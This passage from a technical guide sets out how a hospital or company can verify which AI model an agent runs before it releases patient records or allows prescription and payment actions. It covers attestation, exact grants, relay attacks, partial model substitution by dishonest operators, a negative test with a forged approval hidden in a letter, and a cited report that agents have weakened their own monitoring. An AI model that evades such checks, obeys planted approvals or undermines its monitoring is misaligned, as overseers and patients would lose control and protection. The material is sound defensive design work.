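5. **Dispatch.** The gateway checks that the policy hasn't changed and sends the order with its own credential, which the agent never holds.
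6. **Guard.** The pharmacy system applies the change only if the prescription is still version 7.

The hospital would check the model's identity in step 2, using the attestation and the signed statement in the manifest. The gateway does not check them again, so it would not detect a change of model by the operator afterwards. But the new model could use the grant only for the change that the cardiologist approved. An exact grant therefore makes a late substitution much less dangerous than a general permission to edit prescriptions would.

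He and Yu tested steps 4 to 6. They created 82 single-use permissions and had up to 128 clients at a time try to claim the same one, for a total of 6,560 attempts. Exactly one attempt succeeded for each permission. In 12 further scenarios, the software issued no grant when a tool's output contained a false statement that an administrator had approved the action. It also rejected requests whose target or parameters had changed after approval.

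In another scenario, the target made a change but its reply was lost. The gateway recorded the outcome as unknown and refused a second attempt. Otherwise, an agent that retried a prescription order to halve the dose could halve it twice. The hospital should also write such orders as "set to 5 mg", which leaves the dose at 5 mg if the order runs again.

The evidence check in step 2 exists only as a specification. The tests replaced it with a short script, so they did not measure how well the design would judge identity evidence. They also used a mock target and ran on a single workstation. One scenario deliberately used a policy that was too permissive, and the software carried out a harmful action. KedgeFlow refuses new actions when its shared store is unavailable, which He and Yu accept as a drawback of the design.

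The rule offers no protection if the agent can reach the pharmacy system without a grant, for example by logging in directly with its account. The hospital has to find every such route, including old access keys and administrators' tools, and either close it or put the same check in front of it.

### When the approved model passes work to another agent

If the approved agent hands part of the job to a second agent that runs on another model, the hospital has to identify every model that reads the record or whose output the order depends on. If the hospital checked only the first agent, that agent could send the patient's history to a model the hospital has not approved. The records server should therefore release the data to each agent separately and forbid them to forward it.

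The second agent's authority also needs a check. Saxe, Lombardo and colleagues (2025) argue that agents should stop impersonating users and instead prove what the user has authorised them to do, while remaining identifiable as separate parties. Otherwise, a log may show that an employee's account opened a system but not whether the employee or an agent did it (FedScoop, *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*). NIST describes a proposed standard, Transaction Tokens, that would carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents and help to narrow it at each step. The capability-bound certificate does something similar with its list of allowed models, but neither credential proves which model the second agent is running.

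An unverified agent also affects everything that comes after it. Zhou states this as the Chain Verifiability Theorem. Take a chain v₀ → v₁ → … → vₙ, in which v₀ is a person and the rest are agents, each working on the output of the one before. The chain's verifiability depth is the position of the first agent whose work nobody can check:

depth = min{ j ≥ 1 : nobody can verify vⱼ }

If the depth is k, nobody can trace any later agent's output back to v₀ through verified work, even if each later agent passes its own check.

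The proof extends the earlier example of two agents handling an invoice. Suppose v₁ extracts the patient's kidney function from the record, v₂ calculates the dose and v₃ writes the order. If nobody can verify v₁, the order may be based on a kidney result that an unknown model made up, even though v₂ and v₃ pass their checks.

The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, and it concerns where an output came from, not whether it is correct. Its practical value is in showing where to spend effort. Zhou concludes that models with reproducible output should go in the middle of a chain, where replay can check them, and less reproducible ones should go last. If an unverifiable agent has to go in the middle, a checkpoint should follow it, such as a human review, a hardware attestation or a second run of the same work. Zhou also concludes that the log should mark the break and later agents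 should lose some of their access.

The advice on placement depends on how good the replay check is, and Zhou's own error rates for free text are high. A checkpoint is more useful and can be very simple. An ordinary program could compare the extracted kidney result with the value in the laboratory's database, and if they match, it doesn't matter which model copied the number.

Small risks also add up in long chains of agents. If each of three agents has an independent 1% chance of running the wrong model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If the gate wrongly refuses each approved model 5% of the time, it will stop about 14% of chains of three approved models. This is a good reason for a hospital to use a single agent when one can do the job.

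### Testing the rule before relying on it

A trial by the telecoms companies Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone offers a useful model for introducing access rules. AI agents in the trial turn contracts into network access policies. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* lists four safeguards before a policy takes effect: a dry run, human approval of high-risk changes, a controlled rollout, and negative testing, in which the team deliberately supplies conflicting or incomplete data.

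The hospital can begin with negative tests on a copy of its systems that contains invented patients.

| Test | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Runs an older release, a quantised copy and a further-trained copy in turn | Refusal and an alert each time |
| Switch after the check | Attests to the approved model, then sends the work to another machine | The other machine cannot decrypt the record, and the order has no valid statement |
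| Expired evidence | Presents an attestation that is 16 minutes old | A request for a new one, then refusal |
| Replayed evidence | Resends an earlier attestation with its old nonce | Refusal |
| Contradiction | Pairs a statement for one version with an attestation for another | Refusal and an alert |
| Verifier outage | Shuts the verifier down for 20 minutes | Reading stops when the last result is 15 minutes old; no orders go through |
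| Forged approval | Hides "the pharmacist has approved this" in a letter | No effect on the decision |
| Other routes | Logs in to the records server with the agent's account | The server rejects the login |

*Negative tests for the example rule.*

The substitution test should use close relatives of the approved model, because a gate that rejects only obviously different models would miss the most likely mistakes. The tester should also run each substitute with evidence copied from the approved model, since someone passing off a different model is unlikely to submit that model's real hash.

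The hospital learns little about false refusals from these tests. To measure them, it can do a dry run, in which the policy service decides on real requests but doesn't enforce the result. Staff must first confirm the endpoint by other means, or they won't know which refusals were false. At 200 requests a day, the service would make 2,800 decisions in two weeks. If 56 of those were refusals, the false refusal rate would be 2%, with a 95% margin of error of about half a percentage point.

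That margin assumes refusals are independent, and they often won't be. A single expired certificate could cause all 56 in one morning. The hospital should therefore sort refusals by cause and fix the common causes before it begins enforcing the rule in one clinic. It should also time how long a doctor takes to get the same information after a refusal, because that delay is the main harm a refusal does.

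None of this works without a log that records which evidence decided each case. For the 8:50 request, an entry might look like this:

```
08:50:12   change prescription, test patient 4471, rule version 3
user       treating this patient: yes; delegation valid to 09:00
host       contract in force
evidence   attestation: valid, 10 minutes old, approved entry 12
           statement for this order: missing after 5 seconds
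result     READ-ONLY
decided by missing statement for this order
```

If the entry contained only the result, staff could not tell a fault on the host's side from an attempted deception. The hospital should also keep the evidence, because an auditor may later learn that a signing key was stolen and need to find every decision that relied on that key.

The system that receives the request should write the log. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a founder of the security company Mitiga, notes that agents have weakened their own monitoring. It advises companies to keep logs out of an agent's reach and to treat the agent's account of what it did as an unverified claim. It also recommends an inventory that lists every agent's owner, access and model. Mitiga sells security services, but the advice is inexpensive to follow and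 agrees with NIST's tenet on records.

### Who the rule shuts out

A provider can fail the rule without doing anything wrong. Zhou observes that most services that sell access to language models lack the hardware for attestation. A small company may rent ordinary GPUs, and a rural clinic may run an open model on its own computer. The clinic can hash its model file to check it, but it can't prove the result to a hospital. Its request for a record would fail under the example rule even if it ran exactly the weights the hospital had approved.

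The hospital can reduce this harm while keeping the check. It can specify what the evidence must establish, rather than a particular product, and accept any method that meets that requirement. It can also offer more limited access, as the example rule does when it redacts the record for a host with a signed statement. But fairness to small providers is a weak reason to release whole patient records on poor evidence, because the patients would bear the loss.

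Attestation also makes relying parties dependent on a few hardware makers, because Intel, AMD, Nvidia and Amazon control the keys and certificates behind the main systems. If a maker stops supporting an older chip or withdraws its certificates after an attack, a gate may start refusing every machine that uses that chip. A hospital that has tested and approved its model on two makers' hardware could keep running it on the other maker's machines.

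People can object strongly to this kind of requirement, as a 2023 dispute over web browsers shows. Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let a website request an attestation from a visitor's browser. A third party, such as the maker of the operating system, would have checked the device and signed a verdict, and the website's operator would have decided whether to trust it.

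The engineers wanted to help websites detect bots, fake advertising views and cheating in online games. Websites already tried to do this by collecting details about each visitor's device, which can also be used to track people. A signed verdict could have replaced some of that data collection. The engineers said they did not want to interfere with browser extensions. They also suggested withholding the attestation from a small share of eligible devices, to deter websites from turning away everyone without one.

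Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, opposed the proposal. It argued that anyone who follows the web's common standards should be able to take part, and that Google had not explained how the proposal would make real progress against fraud. The makers of the Brave and Vivaldi browsers also objected, as did the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Critics feared that websites would reject modified browsers, ad blockers and less common operating systems, and that a few large companies would decide which software counted as trustworthy. Google dropped the proposal in November 2023 and turned to a narrower one for media inside Android apps.

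The critics' case is weaker against a single hospital, which deals with a few companies under contract and has a duty to protect its patients. It would be much stronger against a dominant supplier of medical-records software that required one maker's attestation from every agent at every hospital. The engineers' safeguard would not work for patient records, since a gate that regularly waived its evidence requirement would let in some of the models it was built to stop. A better protection is for each hospital to keep its own list of accepted evidence, publish the reasons for it, and give a refused provider a way to have its model tested.

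## Keeping the decision valid while the model runs

A gate grants access before the model answers, so the model can change in between. If the hospital verifies the agent's model at 8:40, a different model may answer another request at 8:50 while the permission is still open. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. Many such switches have ordinary causes, which providers document.

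### Ordinary reasons for a switch

Load balancing spreads requests over several machines or companies. OpenRouter, for example, passes requests to many companies that host models. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the service normally picks a host at random for each request, favoring hosts that are cheap, fast and reliable. The hosts may run the same open model at different precisions. Follow-up requests stay with one host only while it still has the conversation cached, so a check on the host that served the first request may not apply to the host that serves the tenth.

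One company's servers can differ too. Anthropic said in 2025 that it runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google and aims for the same quality on each. In January 2026, mismatched settings between its servers made the load balancer overload some of them, according to Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026). Customers saw errors for about two hours. The mismatch may not have affected the model's answers, but it shows that servers behind one model name don't always have the same settings.

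Fallback means a second model answers when the requested one doesn't. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes safety classifiers that can decline requests to several Claude models. An agent's operator can ask Anthropic to retry declined requests automatically, so Claude Opus 4.8 may answer a request sent to Claude Fable 5. Useful life sciences work can also trigger the classifiers, so a medical agent could realistically encounter this.

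The reply includes the name of the model that answered, but the agent's software has to check the right part of it. If the requested model stops partway through a streamed reply and a second model takes over, the opening message will already have given the first model's name, and the second model's name appears only later. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic may send further requests in the same conversation straight to the second model, without the marker that normally signals a handover. The hospital may not know that the operator has turned on the feature that switches models.

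A provider can also point an existing name to a new version of a model. The name "chat-latest" points to a recent ChatGPT model, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records updates to it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. More specific names give only partial protection. On 25 September OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, without changing either name. It advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

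A provider can replace a retiring model without the customer doing anything. When two versions of GPT-4o retired on 31 March 2026, Microsoft upgraded its customers' standard deployments of them to GPT-5.1. Microsoft schedules these upgrades region by region, so a company's offices in different regions could briefly have different models.

Sometimes only the harness changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a wave of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in its coding agent, Claude Code, and two related products. The service that supplies the model was unaffected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that each change reached a different share of users on a different schedule. A check of the weights would have passed throughout those six weeks, so a company that approved the whole agent would also have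 to check the harness version.

### Deliberate substitution of some requests

A dishonest operator can use the approved model for most requests and a cheaper one for the rest. This saves less money than replacing the model completely, but tests are less likely to detect it. The operator can also choose which requests to divert. Long records cost the most to process, so diverting only those could produce a large share of the savings, and a test of short questions would not detect the substitution.

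If a permission lasts T minutes and the agent makes r requests a minute, an operator who switches models just after the check can send up to r × T requests to the wrong model before the permission ends. The hospital's agent makes 200 requests in a ten-hour day, or one every three minutes, so at most five would go to the wrong model during a 15-minute permission. An agent that works through a customer database at 40 requests a minute could send 600 in the same 15 minutes.

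An accidental switch is equally likely at any point in the period, so on average it exposes half that number. This gives a way to choose T. Let k be the cost of a check, s the number of accidental switches per minute, and L the expected loss for each request that a wrong model handles. If every check reveals a switch, the average cost per minute is

k/T + s × (rT/2) × L

which is lowest when

T = √(2k / (s × r × L))

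Suppose, for illustration, that a check costs one cent, the model is accidentally switched once every 30 days, and each wrongly handled request costs €100. The hospital should then check about every five minutes. If each wrongly handled request costs €10,000, the best interval falls to about half a minute. That is shorter than the three minutes between the agent's requests, so the hospital might as well run a check for each request.

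The formula doesn't work for deliberate switches, because an operator who knows when each check will happen can switch back to the verified model for it. More frequent checks make this more inconvenient, but the operator could still send nearly every request to the wrong model.

### Suspending and granting need different evidence

A statistical test can't protect the requests it uses, because its result comes after they have been sent. API-TAIL, the text-based audit that allows for normal differences in settings, used 200 requests to look for 10% substitution, so about 20 requests would go to the wrong model before the test finished. If the test detects the substitution only 69% of the time and the auditor repeats it until it does, the average rises to 29 misdirected requests. The auditor can use invented patients for the test, but the operator may be sending real records to the wrong model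 at the same time.

Passing such a test is also weak evidence about any particular request. If an operator diverts one request in ten at random, the next one has a 10% chance of going to the wrong model even if the test has just passed. An alarm is more useful because it suggests a problem with the service as a whole, which is a good reason to suspend a permission. To grant a permission, the hospital needs evidence about the machine that will receive the record, or about the call that produced the order.

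Suspensions can also disrupt honest services. API-TAIL's false-alarm rate was as high as 6.9% on one honest service, so a daily test could suspend that service about once every two weeks. The hospital could repeat the test immediately and restore access if the service passes. But if a test detects a real substitution only 69% of the time, a dishonest operator would pass a single repeat 31% of the time. Requiring two passes in a row would reduce that to about 10%, if the tests are independent.

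When collecting evidence for every call is impractical, checking a random sample can still help. Suppose the host must first record its answers in a form it can't alter, and the hospital then requests a cryptographic proof for a random one in ten. On average, the host would be caught on its tenth answer from the wrong model. That would only justify suspending access, because the first nine would already have reached clinicians.

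### Pinned versions and short-lived credentials

Pinning means requesting one fixed release instead of a name that can later point to a different one. An OpenRouter customer can also restrict requests to a chosen host and precision, and turn off backup hosts. An Anthropic customer can leave fallback off or name up to three permitted models that it has already tested. Microsoft says a deployment on its service upgrades automatically when its model is retired, unless the customer chooses otherwise. With the NoAutoUpgrade option, the deployment stops working instead.

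The main drawback of pinning is reduced availability. A request fails if its only permitted host is down, and providers eventually retire pinned versions. For reading patient records or paying large invoices, a failed request is usually better than an answer from an untested model. But pinning is only an instruction, and a dishonest provider can ignore it. The agent's software should also compare the model name in every reply with the one it requested. This check takes very little computation and would catch many of the ordinary switches described above.

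A short-lived credential limits how long the hospital relies on one check. The process has four steps:

1. The policy service checks the identity evidence.
2. It issues a signed token that names the permission, the agent's public key and the approved model.
3. The records server accepts the token until it expires.
4. The agent presents new evidence to get another token.

A token's lifetime should be counted from the time of the attestation. If the policy service accepts a 15-minute-old attestation and then issues a token valid for another 15 minutes, the records server may rely on evidence that is half an hour old. With a 15-minute limit, a token based on an 8:40 attestation should expire at 8:55, even if the service issues it at 8:50. Short lifetimes require more frequent checks and leave less time to repair a broken verifier before tokens expire.

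Ordinary access keys need expiry dates to limit what a thief can do with a stolen key, but an expiry date doesn't guard against a change of model. Since September 2026, OpenAI has let customers set an expiry date on new keys, and administrators can impose a maximum lifetime.

### Checking again before an action

The hospital can ask for a new attestation, with a new nonce, before each prescription change. Signing one takes only milliseconds, so most of the delay comes from the network. However, a new signature can cover an old measurement. Software that hashes the weights when it starts may report the same hash all day, and that hash is useful only if the weights can't change in the meantime.

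Li, Ma and Yan (2026) measured the effect of this gap in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, using a small open model with a private adapter inside a protected machine. In one experiment, they replaced the base model's file after the software had checked its hash but before the inference program loaded it. All 180 outputs changed when the program reopened the file, but none changed when it used the in-memory copy that the software had already checked. Storing the file on a read-only disk image also prevented the change. A hospital should ask which of these protections its host uses, because the hash check passes with or without them.

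The hospital's rule for prescriptions also requires a signed statement for each order. One statement may not be enough, because an agent can call its model 20 times before it writes an order. If only the last call has a statement, an unapproved model may have read the blood test that the dose depends on. Signing every call would close that gap, but somebody would have to store the statements, match them to the right order and persuade the host to produce them.

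### Tying an attestation to the connection

A new nonce prevents a host from reusing an old attestation, but the host can still borrow a current one from another machine. In this relay attack, the operator runs the approved model on a protected machine, A, and a cheaper model on an ordinary machine, B:

1. The hospital connects to B and sends a nonce.
2. B forwards the nonce to A.
3. A signs a genuine attestation that includes the nonce.
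4. B returns the attestation, and the hospital sends the patient's record to B.

Every check passes because the attestation is genuine and current, but it describes the wrong machine. The remedy is to include the public key of the encrypted connection in the attestation. Li and colleagues have the protected machine compute

d = SHA512(protocol, nonce, K, session, role, workload, H(log))

where K is the public key of the connection and SHA512 is a standard hash function. The other values identify the session, the party asking, the program and the record of how the machine started. The hardware signs d together with its measurements.

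The hospital then computes d itself, using the key it sees on the connection. If it is connected to B, the key is B's and the two values differ, so the hospital does not send the record. The check would succeed if B passed the encrypted traffic to A without decrypting it, but this does no harm because only A can read the record and the approved model answers.

Li and colleagues altered the values in two genuine attestations in 18 ways, and their verifier rejected every altered version. Requests through the complete service were 0.94% slower than requests run directly on the model in the same protected machine. This figure excludes any slowdown from the protected hardware itself, and it comes from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

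Redesigning the service may be a bigger burden. The encrypted connection has to end inside the protected machine, but many services decrypt requests at a load balancer. The host would have to move decryption into the protected machine, and each machine that might receive a record would need its own attestation. The approved software must also be unable to forward the decrypted record elsewhere.

### Revocation

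The reason for trusting a model can disappear even when the model stays the same. The hospital might discover that the developer had seen its accuracy test beforehand, which makes the result worthless. The model would still pass every identity check because it is still the approved model. The hospital would have to remove it from the approved list and end the permissions that depended on its approval.

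The policy service can stop issuing tokens immediately, but existing ones remain valid until they expire. If that delay is too long, the records server has to check a revocation list at each request. A simpler method is to put the version number of the approved list in every token. When the hospital raises the number, the server rejects all older tokens. Every agent then needs a new token immediately, so the verifier must be able to handle all their requests at once.

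| Event | Open permissions | Earlier decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation result withdrawn | End those granted for the affected model | Recheck outputs that relied on the ability in question |
| Signing key leaked | End those that relied on the key; accept statements signed with a new key | Recheck those made since the earliest possible date of the leak |
| Hardware flaw published | End those on affected machines until the host installs a fix | Find out whether the host or an outsider could have used the flaw |

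*What to do when the basis for a permission fails.*

A thief with a leaked key can put any date on a false statement, so the hospital can't accept a statement just because it is dated before the leak. It needs independent evidence of when it received the statement, such as its own log.

After a hardware flaw becomes public, a strict gate may refuse every machine a host has. Li and colleagues met a mild form of this problem. Their cloud provider's platform reported out-of-date security updates, and their strict policy rejected all six attestations tested under it. They then wrote a policy that accepted this status for the experiment. A hospital in that position should first find out what the missing update fixes. If the flaw could let someone forge an attestation, the hospital should stop releasing records until the host has installed the fix. The hospital can still let the agent draft orders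 from information the agent already has.

Revocation protects future requests, but it can't recall data that the agent's host has already received. Suppose the hospital discovers a leaked key at 10:00, after the agent has read 12 records and prepared three prescription changes that are waiting for a signature. The hospital can cancel all three changes. It can also ask the host to delete the 12 records, but it can't reliably confirm that every copy is gone.

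The hospital can reduce this problem in advance. Releasing each record only when a task needs it limits how much data can be exposed. A short delay before an action takes effect gives staff time to cancel it, though a delay isn't acceptable for an urgent drug. When something goes wrong, staff should stop the queued actions first, then revoke the open permissions, and use the log to work out which data has already left.

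### Planning an upgrade

A gate that works perfectly will refuse a new model until somebody approves it, so an upgrade can look like an attack. Suppose the company's finance agent runs on the version of GPT-5 released in August 2025. OpenAI announced on 11 June 2026 that it would shut this version down on 11 December. The replacement it now recommends, GPT-6.1 Sol, came out on 29 September, which left the finance team 73 days to test it. The team could proceed as follows:

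1. **Watch the date.** OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in a form that software can read, so the company can set up an automatic warning.
2. **Repeat the approval test.** The team runs the same genuine and forged invoices through both versions with fallback turned off. Inspect, the testing tool from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has an option that lets a second model answer declined questions. With that option on, the score could describe a mixture of two models.
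3. **Prepare the evidence.** The new version needs its own signed statements or certificates, and any behavioural test needs new reference outputs.
4. **Approve both versions.** The team adds the new version to the list before any real invoices reach it, and gives the old one an end date.
5. **Move gradually.** After a dry run of the gate, the team moves a small share of the payments and compares the results with the old version's.
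6. **Remove the old version.** Once all the payments have moved, the team takes it off the list.

The overlap in step 4 is necessary because few upgrades happen all at once. On deployments with reserved capacity, Microsoft can move a customer's traffic over 20 to 30 minutes, during which either version may answer. A gate that accepted only one version would reject requests from the other. Testing the exact replacement may also be difficult. Before Microsoft upgraded the GPT-4o deployments in March, the replacement, GPT-5.1, wasn't available in the standard deployment type, so customers had to test it in another type.

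During the trial, the team should count the model's own refusals separately from the gate's. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* warns that this model declines materially more requests than earlier Claude models. If the team mixed the two counts, it might loosen the gate to fix a problem the gate didn't cause. It might also be tempted to turn on fallback to a second model, which it would have to approve as well.

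Some retirements leave no time for these steps. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for its main models but may give less for safety or compliance reasons, and Microsoft reserves a similar right. A company that can't do without the agent should keep a second model approved, preferably from another provider. This doubles much of the testing, so many companies will find it cheaper to have staff pay the invoices for a few weeks.

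Step 6 is easy to forget because leaving the old version on the list causes no errors. But an operator that left an old copy running would then keep passing the gate, and a behavioural test such as API-TAIL might not reveal the old copy.
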